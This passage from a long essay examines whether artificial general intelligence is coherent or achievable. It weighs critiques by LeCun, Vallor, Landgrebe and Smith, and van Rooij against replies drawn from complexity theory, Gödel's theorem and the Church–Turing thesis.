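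4gravitons makes a similar reply, using the word processor as an analogy. No scientist would treat processing words as a single capacity. Typewriters already did some of it, and people still earn a living by writing. But everyone knows what a word processor is, and word processors drastically changed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could likewise be a package of capacities, covering enough intellectual tasks that employers would stop hiring people to do them. 4gravitons accepts Vallor's point about science, and that nobody can extrapolate "general intelligence" to any future machine they like.

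Critics can answer that using the word implies the bad theory. Togelius, a computer scientist, had written a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence* before he objected, in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), that talk of AGI arriving suggests a single thing, a single event and perhaps a single quantity. He writes that people who believe in these should argue for each of them and not "smuggle them in via terminology". Instead of "When will AGI arrive?", Vallor would ask which capabilities people and the planet need and don't yet have. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, by the blogger malm, quotes her telling the meeting to ask "what exactly does the machine do?" This is good advice for anyone making a forecast or a policy. It also suggests how to repair the concept, because a long and definite enough list of answers would define AGI.

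Pinker himself compared the g factor in passing to horsepower, which is a meaningful variable although it doesn't explain how cars move. James Watt popularised the unit in the 1780s so that customers could judge how many horses a steam engine would replace, and engineers now apply it to petrol and electric motors, which work in completely different ways. Economic definitions of AGI have much the same purpose, which is to judge how much human work a machine could replace. But horsepower measures one physical quantity, the rate of doing work, and there is no comparable unit for adding a machine's bookkeeping to its legal drafting. The concept of AGI therefore doesn't need a mechanism to be meaningful, but it still lacks an agreed way to combine different abilities into one measure.

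### Whether people are general

LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years a leading AI researcher at Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He objected that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he said only looks general. In July 2026 he was still calling the G in AGI nonsense.

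*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026), is the fullest statement of this argument. They argue that evolution tuned people for surviving in the physical world. Walking feels easy to us but is hard for machines, and chess is the reverse, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player in history, yet programs that are not particularly difficult to write can beat him. He is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at it. Some animals navigate by echo, which people do poorly if at all. We feel general, they write, because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

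Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and said he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Hassabis was describing an idealised brain and LeCun an actual one.

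LeCun's argument is strong against a machine that can do anything at all, and the paper supports it with the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning methods. The argument is weak against a machine that can do anything humans can do. If human abilities cover a narrower range than we like to think, then AGI in this sense is a smaller target. The Carlsen example also concerns how well people play chess, not how many kinds of things they can do. An ordinary person who plays chess badly but also cooks, drives and argues about politics has a far wider range than the program that beats Carlsen.

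Biologists face a similar problem with fitness, which is roughly an organism's expected success in leaving descendants. Fitness always depends on the environment. No organism would be fit everywhere, and the traits that make a cactus fit have little in common with those that make a shark fit. Biologists still find the concept indispensable. They also call some species generalists, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite ecologists who describe generalists as suited to various environments without being ideal for any. "General" in AGI can be read in the same modest way.

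Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are only arguing about a word. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field, and that the belief in human generality has led people to aim at imitating humans, a goal they consider far too limited. They ask that any definition be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They reject definitions that cover every computable environment because finite resources could never achieve them, and the one in OpenAI's charter because testing it would mean measuring performance on an ever-growing set of tasks. They find Hassabis's definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", inconsistent because it calls something general that isn't. Hassabis could remove that inconsistency by renaming his goal "human-range AI", without changing the machine he hopes to build.

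They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect such systems to specialise, since training a model on many tasks at once can make it worse at each, and they argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Their prediction that AI will specialise is about engineering, and it could be true even if AGI is a coherent idea.

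The replacement is more ambitious than most versions of AGI. Any system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would satisfy the definitions of AGI based on learning, so anyone who considers it a sensible goal can hardly call human-range AGI incoherent. Its definition covers tasks that have "utility", but the paper doesn't define utility and treats the choice between economic value, social agreement and other standards as a separate matter. LeCun's own idea of intelligence also sounds fairly general. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he ties it to solving new problems without prior training, and borrows a saying attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget that intelligence is what you do when you don't know.

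Togelius asks what the human range contains, which is a more awkward question for the human-range reading. He asks whether falling in love, tying shoelaces or being a good friend counts as thinking. The most defensible definition of AGI he could construct was a system that does about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical ones, with minimal instruction and at a cost and quality that compete with an average professional. He then rejected it because technology keeps changing which tasks are important. Monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and typesetting and spellchecking were jobs until machines took them over. He says the definition, taken literally, implies that we have already reached AGI several times.

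One could fix the list of important tasks as of January 2025, but AGI would then mean something else a year later, which Togelius finds strangely short-lived for such a famous idea. If the list instead included every task that will ever become important, nobody could tell whether a system qualified without waiting decades.

The fixed list is better than he allows. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a set basket of goods, and inflation is still real even though they revise the basket. "This system can do 90% of the listed tasks of January 2025" would likewise be a claim that could turn out true or false. His historical comparison also overlooks a difference in scale, since the printing press took over one kind of intellectual work and no single machine has ever taken over 90% of an era's intellectual work. Using a fixed list does mean giving up the idea of AGI as one permanent threshold,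 which is usually what people have in mind when they talk about life before and after AGI.

### Values in the definition

Choosing what goes on such a list means deciding which abilities matter. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that this is unavoidable because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. For example, calling an act cruel means both describing and condemning it. Likewise, calling behaviour intelligent means describing it and, to some degree, approving of it. They also count health and well-being as thick concepts.

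They find such judgements throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A team led by Meredith Ringel Morris at Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of its framework without explaining why, whereas a test suggested by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. The DeepMind team set out only to provide a common language for comparing systems, but it rejected purely economic measures, arguing that people also value other things.

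These choices can have large consequences. In their 2025 paper against AGI as a "north-star goal", Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. No study of intelligence could have produced that figure. They also warn that vague goals make for bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim about something undefined, and that a "generality debt" builds up when developers put off deciding what a tool is for because it is supposed to do everything. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

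None of this shows that general intelligence is unreal. Health is just as value-laden, and no single mechanism produces it, since sound bones, a working immune system and a stable mood have little in common. Doctors and patients can disagree about whether slightly raised blood pressure or ordinary grief should count as illness, partly because they disagree about what makes a life go well, but nobody doubts that a person with untreated cholera is ill. People can agree completely about clear cases of a concept while disputing the borderline ones.

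Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept much of this. They compare AGI with privacy and fairness, which are also contested, and say that this is not inherently a problem. They cite the view that disagreement about privacy is useful because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. They object to AGI as the goal of a research field, whereas Vallor denies that general intelligence refers to anything.

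They also consider whether better definitions would be enough. They can't rule it out, but they doubt it, because the wish for one grand unifying aim draws people to AGI, and because the words "intelligence" and "general" will feed hype however carefully someone defines them. Those may be good reasons for researchers to aim at something else, but they don't affect whether a machine could meet a particular definition, since a machine could do everything on a list even if someone wrote the list for bad reasons.

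The comparison with health also helps the critics, because doctors, patients, insurers and courts all argue over what counts as an illness and none of them can settle it alone, whereas companies that hope to profit from AGI have written several of its best-known definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warned in 2024 that if only large corporations promote their visions of AGI, whose values win will depend on power. They called for more democratic ways to decide which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

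## The view that no computer could match human intelligence

Other critics accept that people have general intelligence but argue that no computer could ever match it. They come closest to putting AGI in the same class as faster-than-light travel, because they try to derive its impossibility from a specific result, usually a mathematical one. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) sorts these arguments by the limit they appeal to. Some critics think that human thought includes something uncomputable. Others think that matching it is intractable, or that a machine could match it but could never learn how from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy found that even the arguments precise enough to state mathematically are far from a proof.

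### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a machine could check every proof. His result applies to any such system, F, that covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it has no proof of G, so G is true.

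The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against mechanical minds in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books. Suppose a program proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician could prove. Its output matches that of a formal system F, so it can never prove the corresponding G. But a mathematician who understands Gödel's theorem can see that G is true, and so can do something the program can't. Penrose concluded that brains use some physical process that no Turing machine could simulate, though nobody has found one.

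The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would also have to know that F is consistent. But F here is a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, which would be far too long and messy for anyone to check. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and people have no proof of theirs either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this reply in 1960.

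Even careful mathematicians have held inconsistent beliefs. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that people correct such mistakes when they notice them, but a program could do the same. Turing had told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

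William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is uncomputable. He adds that no such argument has been generally accepted in the way that Turing's proof about halting programs has.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at Buffalo, rely instead on the theory of complex systems in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They define AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They hold that AGI is impossible in much the same way as a perpetual motion machine, and that no machine will ever match even the general abilities of a crow.

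Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks their argument into numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. AI uses mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to build a model that predicts how a complex system will behave.
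5. So nobody can engineer a machine as intelligent as a person, and AGI is impossible.

It would follow that superhuman machines are impossible too, and that machines will never rule the world.

Rapaport instead sees AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, and copying a brain is at most one way to find out. He also notes that the first step refers to modelling the brain's *functions*. That wording allows something other than a brain to perform them.

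The second step depends on what "complex" means. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with ones that follow strict rules and that people can predict almost exactly. In a complex system, averaging over time or space loses information, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation is like this, since a remark can refer to something said an hour ago. But computers can handle that kind of dependence. A modern language model predicts each word from everything in its context, which can be as long as a book.

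Landgrebe and Smith also describe complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. Rapaport objects that this makes the fourth step true almost by definition. It also makes the second step much harder to establish, because showing the brain is complex in this sense would require showing that nobody can model it, which is the point in dispute. Landgrebe and Smith took much of their account from a textbook by Stefan Thurner and colleagues. Rapaport quotes the same textbook, in which Thurner and colleagues reject the idea that complex systems will never be understood and call them "algorithmic".

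### Copying a brain and matching what it does

Rapaport's most important reply is to the third step, and it depends on the difference between simulating and emulating. In his terms, one system simulates another if it produces the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing long multiplication, because it gets the same answers without carrying digits on paper. AGI as most people define it requires at most simulation. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on this point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Nor does a machine have to match one particular person, since it need only fall within the wide range of human abilities.

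Landgrebe and Smith reply that any AGI, however it works inside, would have to act in a world full of complex systems, such as other people. They write that inexact predictions aren't good enough for a machine that replaces humans in complex tasks, and when discussing self-driving cars, they call for reliability that only mathematical proof can give.

People don't meet that standard either. Human drivers can't prove that they will avoid a crash, and Rapaport suggests judging driverless cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents overall, even if some are of a new kind. He also cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model must leave out most of the world, because anyone who tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. If people manage with partial models, the lack of a complete one can't be what stops machines.

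### Whether the obstacle is mathematical

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology can't do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution. They say they mean mainly the third, and give the halting problem as an example.

But Turing proved his result about halting, and Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. He distinguishes two claims that they conflate: that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method could exist. The book's evidence supports the first claim, but its conclusion depends on the second. The wording often shows this, as when the book rules out modelling the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics".

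Landgrebe and Smith argue that closing the gap would take a new method, which would require a discovery even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. They say that physicists as great as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance possible. In University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), Smith says of this revolution, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport calls the reference to these physicists an appeal to authority, and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He concludes that the book shows a practical limit of present methods, not a logical one.

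The closest they come to a general reason is their claim that any approximate model of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. This is true of many systems. Two simulations of the atmosphere that start with tiny differences will soon forecast different weather. But a simulation that can't predict next month's storms can still produce realistic ones. Similarly, nobody can predict exactly what another person will say next month, but people still talk sensibly to each other, and a machine wouldn't need that ability to do so either.

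People also build things they cannot fully predict. Rapaport found that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that resist mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers.

All this weakens the comparison with perpetual motion. Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains obey the laws of physics, and they don't claim that an AGI would break any, so their case that AGI is impossible has to rest on mathematics alone. Goertzel and Pennachin complained in 2007 that people treated AGI like perpetual motion even though no known science ruled it out. Rapaport thinks the obstacle Landgrebe and Smith describe makes AGI, at most, so difficult that it might as well be impossible, which is how atomic power looked to Rutherford.

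### How the claims about conversation have fared

The book's first edition, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, made definite claims about language. One section is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. They expected such systems to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, and to keep failing to understand puns. Smith said in the Buffalo release that GPT-3, then a leading language model, mixed convincing text with so many embarrassing errors that its successes looked like "clever parlor tricks".

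These claims now look wrong. Chatbots can hold long conversations on almost any subject and easily explain puns. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges exchange messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then identify the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for about 60 years. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the model supplied the main idea and leading mathematicians then checked it.

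Landgrebe and Smith could say that five minutes is a short time, and that they were writing about whole conversations of any kind. Language models still make mistakes that no competent adult would make, and the same Nautilus article describes a new test on which some newer models do worse than older ones. Rapaport himself thought in 2024 that programs like ChatGPT only seemed to understand, because they lacked real abilities to remember, reason and revise their beliefs. But he added that nobody had shown these abilities to be uncomputable.

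The progress is a problem for the book's argument because Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. If so, each improvement in conversation is a step towards the AGI they call impossible. They could argue instead that machines will never master language *perfectly*, but people haven't either, so this would no longer rule out a machine that matches human intelligence.

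### From uncomputable to intractable

A more modest kind of argument grants that human thinking is computable but holds that reproducing it would take too long. It uses terms from complexity theory, which counts a method as fast if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class for which a fast method can at least check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. For example, finding a timetable with no clashes may take a long search, but checking a finished one is quick. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

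Whether P and NP differ is still an open question, so nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods. Researchers in artificial intelligence and mathematics have nevertheless treated NP-hardness as a warning for half a century. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) traces this habit to the early 1970s, when researchers found that many problems they already believed to be intractable were among the hardest in NP. They then accepted NP-hardness as sufficient reason to call a problem intractable.

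The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an early argument of this kind in 2000. To act sensibly, a mind has to work out which of its beliefs an event affects. This is one version of the frame problem, which is intractable in its general form. But as Guerzhoy notes, Fodor didn't claim that people always solve it exactly. Someone who moves a cup doesn't check whether this has changed the capital of France, and occasionally forgets that their keys were under the cup. If people get by with shortcuts, machines may be able to as well.

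### The Ingenia theorem

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors have gone further and published a proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They accept that human cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation, but deny that this makes it feasible to build. They argue that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", so any that companies produce in the short run are "at best decoys".

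"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to create a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for, each pairing a situation with what a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves appropriately in new situations drawn from the same source. The program only has to do noticeably better than guessing. According to the Ingenia theorem, no fast method can do this, given a standard assumption about computational complexity.

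The proof is a reduction, which shows how a solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard. It starts with a source of examples, each an input with the answer 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some program of length K or less gets every answer right, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to tell which.

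Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She treats each input as a "situation" and each answer as the "behaviour", and runs her method on the examples.
2. If a perfect short program exists, then AI-by-Learning has a solution, so her method must return a program that beats guessing.
3. If no short program beats guessing, then whatever her method returns won't beat it either.
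4. She tests the returned program on new examples and counts how many it gets right.

If "noticeably better" meant 60%, for instance, 1,000 new examples would give about 600 correct answers in the first case and about 500 in the second. Luck would rarely shift either figure by more than 50, so she could tell the two cases apart.

Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so Dr Ingenia would now have a fast method for every problem in NP, with a small chance of error from its random samples. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that fast randomised methods can solve BPP, and most believe that BPP doesn't contain all of NP. If they are right, her method cannot exist.

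The reasoning is clear enough to check step by step, unlike most arguments against AGI. The theorem concerns feasibility, not possibility in principle. Even if it fully supported the conclusion, it would apply only to making human-like AI by learning from examples of behaviour, not to other ways of building an AGI.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof works only if Dr Ingenia's method has to succeed on *every* source of examples. In the second half of the reduction, the "behaviour" comes from whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and no step mentions people. Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how the situations and behaviours in the data are distributed. His later taxonomy says that Van Rooij and her colleagues proved that some functions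 are unlearnable under standard assumptions, which is different from proving that human behaviour is one of them.

The objection is strong, as a different example shows. If the situations were photographs and the behaviours were the labels "cat" and "not cat", the same four steps would show that no fast method can learn to recognise cats when it must also cope with every other way of labelling photographs. Yet computers learn to recognise cats without difficulty, because real photographs of cats have regularities that the hardest cases lack.

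Guerzhoy sees two basic barriers to repairing the proof. First, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Second, the analysis would have to account for the inductive biases that every real learning system has, meaning its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. A system that prefers simple patterns will fail on data with no simple pattern but may do well on language. Restricting the theorem to a subset of the data doesn't help much, since somebody would then have to define the subset.

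A defender of the theorem could answer that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the easy cases either. That is true, but a proof was supposed to settle the matter, and this leaves it open. There is also some evidence that human behaviour is an easy case, because children learn to talk and behave like the people around them within a few years, from a limited number of examples. They start with biases that evolution gave them. Engineers may never find equally good ones, but that is a question for research, which the theorem doesn't answer.

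Van Rooij and Guest have since restated the result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without taking up the objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They accept that AI systems may mimic people on narrow, well-defined tasks, but say that the theorem rules out doing so across all domains. They also argue that machines can't automate the creation of scientific theories about cognition, because that is intractable too.

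### What the end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The theorem alone doesn't support the remark about the sun. If a problem has no fast method, the time needed to solve it might grow exponentially, doubling with every extra variable, or it might grow only a little too quickly to count as fast. Exponential growth soon makes a problem hopeless to solve, but the slower growth may be manageable at any size that matters. Until recently, many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that the growth is exponential.

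The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had reduced this considerably, but all still took exponential time in the worst case, and the hypothesis was that every method must.

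OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work that the company released on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic (2026) published another refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

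The 2^o(n) in Anthropic's title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Suppose, as an illustration, that a method took 2^√n steps (not the actual figure for the new algorithms). With 100 variables it would take about a thousand steps, while trying every setting would take about 10³⁰. With 10,000 variables, however, the method would also take about 10³⁰ steps. Such a method makes much larger problems manageable without being fast in the theorists' sense, so the refutation leaves P versus NP open.

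The Ingenia theorem therefore still holds mathematically. It assumes only that fast randomised methods can't solve everything in NP, and an algorithm that beats exponential time without being fast doesn't contradict that. But the new algorithms remove a common reason for inferring that NP-hard problems need exponential time, and so for using the theorem to support claims about astronomical resources. The learning problem could still take exponential time, because translating it into 3-SAT might make it so much larger that the new algorithms wouldn't help. Anyone who claims that it does now has to show it for that problem in particular.

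The episode also shows the risk of relying on unproved assumptions. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and they no longer have that support. The belief that P and NP differ is also unproved, but it is weaker and therefore safer, since it could be true even though the hypothesis was false.

Guerzhoy thinks that assuming P and NP differ may even beg the question here. Suppose that the whole physical process that produced people was an ordinary computation, and that producing beings with human language is intractable if P and NP differ. Then either P equals NP, or human language arose through exponentially unlikely luck. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such luck. His argument works against anyone who says that *no* physical process could feasibly produce human-level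 language. It works less well against van Rooij and her colleagues, because Dr Ingenia's problem involves learning from samples of human behaviour, and evolution didn't work that way.

Complexity results also have a more general weakness as limits on AI. They describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger without bound, usually in the worst case at each size, whereas human abilities involve problems of limited size that are rarely the worst of their kind. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people, since modern cryptography relies on problems that are hard to solve in practice. But people often get good answers to NP-hard problems. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post from before the refutation, describes a world in which AI and other advances deliver most of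 the benefits of a proof of P = NP while encryption stays secure.

### The infinite choice barrier

Some arguments reach the conclusion that AGI is impossible much more easily, because they define AGI as something far beyond human ability. The central claim of one that circulated online in 2025 is called the "infinite choice barrier". The argument starts from the familiar definition of AGI as a system that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Its mathematical part, however, is about a program whose answers are close to optimal for every problem in an infinite space. The next step is the claim that for any program and any margin of error, there is some problem on which the program misses the best answer by at least that margin.

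The proof appeals to Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. But this is a limit on recognising such programs, not on their existence. No program can determine, for every program, whether it always prints zero, yet a program that always prints zero is very easy to write. In the same way, Rice's theorem could at most show that no general test will identify every near-optimal problem-solver.

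A simpler argument proves nearly the same conclusion without Rice's theorem. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program is competent at everything. AGI is therefore impossible if it means universal competence.

But people aren't universally competent either. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop if it found one. Nobody knew for certain whether such a program would ever stop until Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed a proof of the theorem in 1994, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. There is no reason to think people can answer every question of this kind, even with unlimited time. The online argument includes the concession that people "may still be wrong" when they decide questions that no program can. A machine that failed on the same questions as people could still match human intelligence.

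The argument also includes the claim that a program can never form a new concept because it works with a fixed set of symbols, so an AI trained only on Newton's physics could never arrive at Einstein's idea that time is relative. This really would separate people from machines if it were true. But a fixed set of symbols can express new ideas. Einstein set out relativity by combining words and mathematical notation that physicists had been using for years, and a program can combine symbols without limit too. Whether it would ever find the right combination is a fair question, but the answer depends on how well the program searches and learns, which can't be determined from a theorem about finite alphabets.

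## The view that AGI is possible because brains exist

Supporters of AGI have a short answer to anyone who calls it impossible. People already do general intellectual work, and people consist of ordinary matter. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have the abilities that AGI requires.
2. Those abilities come from physical processes, mostly in the brain.
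3. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any such process as accurately as needed.
4. So some program, running on some computer, would have those abilities.

The first two premises already show that matter can do general intellectual work, and the third extends this to computers.

Most opponents reject one of the premises. LeCun rejects the first, that people have the relevant abilities, if AGI means solving any problem at all, but not if it means solving the range of problems humans can. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does the thinking rejects the second. Penrose rejects the third because he thinks brains use uncomputable physics, and Landgrebe and Smith reject it because they think nobody can model a complex system well enough. The philosopher John Searle accepts all three premises but denies that the resulting program would understand anything. Van Rooij and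 her colleagues can accept the whole argument, since they claim only that finding such a program by learning from human behaviour is intractable.

### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

The Church–Turing thesis does not address the premise about simulation, though people often cite it as support. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Jack Copeland stresses that the thesis covers only methods a person could carry out by rote with pencil and paper, in a finite number of steps and without insight or ingenuity.

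The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is strong. Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined rule-following methods of calculation in very different ways, and all their definitions gave the same set of functions. But this is evidence about what a human clerk, which is what "computer" meant in 1936, can work out by following rules. A neuron isn't following written instructions, so the thesis leaves open whether a Turing machine could reproduce what it does.

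Copeland quotes several well-known philosophers who overlooked this, including Searle, who wrote that Church's thesis "trivially" implies that a computer can simulate the brain. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined the most prominent arguments that use the thesis to support the view that computation explains the mind, and found them unsound. That view may still be true, but it needs independent evidence.

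An accelerating Turing machine is an imaginary device that could compute more than the clerk can. It takes one second over its first step, half a second over the second, a quarter over the third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. To find out whether a program ever stops, it writes 0 on its tape, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two seconds the answer is on the tape. No ordinary Turing machine can do this for every program, but the device doesn't contradict the Church–Turing thesis, because no clerk could keep speeding up like that. Copeland calls it an open empirical question whether the universe permits any machine that can compute more than a Turing machine.

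### Deutsch's physical principle

The argument therefore needs a claim about nature, which the Oxford physicist David Deutsch supplied in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. He meant that only a finite part of the machine moves at each step, that this motion depends only on a finite part, and that someone could write down the rule for it in full.

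This principle covers storms, stars and brains as well as clerks, and it is much more demanding than the original thesis. Turing's machine would not satisfy it if classical physics were true. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than there are finite descriptions to feed into the machine. The machine could approximate the system as closely as anyone liked, but it couldn't simulate it perfectly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It would do some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it couldn't compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't.

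Deutsch gave his principle the same standing as the laws of thermodynamics, which experiments support but logic doesn't guarantee. He pointed out that even arithmetic depends on physics. We trust a calculator because we trust the physical theory behind its design, and under different laws of physics it might have been impossible to build one that adds.

Deutsch later applied the idea to AGI in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) hosts in abridged form. He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because a program can in principle emulate everything that physical objects do, in as much detail as one likes. In a line from the full essay quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he added that this universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. "Proved" is too strong, because the 1985 paper showed only that the principle is compatible with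 quantum theory as physicists understand it. That is good support for the premise about simulation, but a discovery in physics could still overturn the premise.

### Whether physics could be uncomputable

Quantum theory alone doesn't rule out such a discovery. Arrighi and Dowek (2011) explain in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* that the theory's basic rules, taken literally, permit a process that would solve the halting problem. They ask which further assumptions about nature would exclude such a process.

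Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, answered this for classical physics in 1980. He assumed that the same laws hold everywhere and at all times, that a finite region holds a finite amount of information, that information travels at a limited speed, and that everything outside some finite region starts out blank. If space is divided into equal cubes, each cube then has a finite number of possible states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of nearby cubes. One finite table therefore gives the rule for every cube, and a computer can apply it repeatedly to work out what happens.

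Arrighi and Dowek show that uncomputable behaviour can return if any one of these assumptions fails. If the laws varied from place to place, for example, the pattern of variation could encode which programs stop. They also prove a quantum version of the theorem. A single quantum bit has infinitely many possible states, so they assume instead that measuring a finite region can give only finitely many results. They must also assume that the digits of the numbers describing a state cannot encode uncomputable information.

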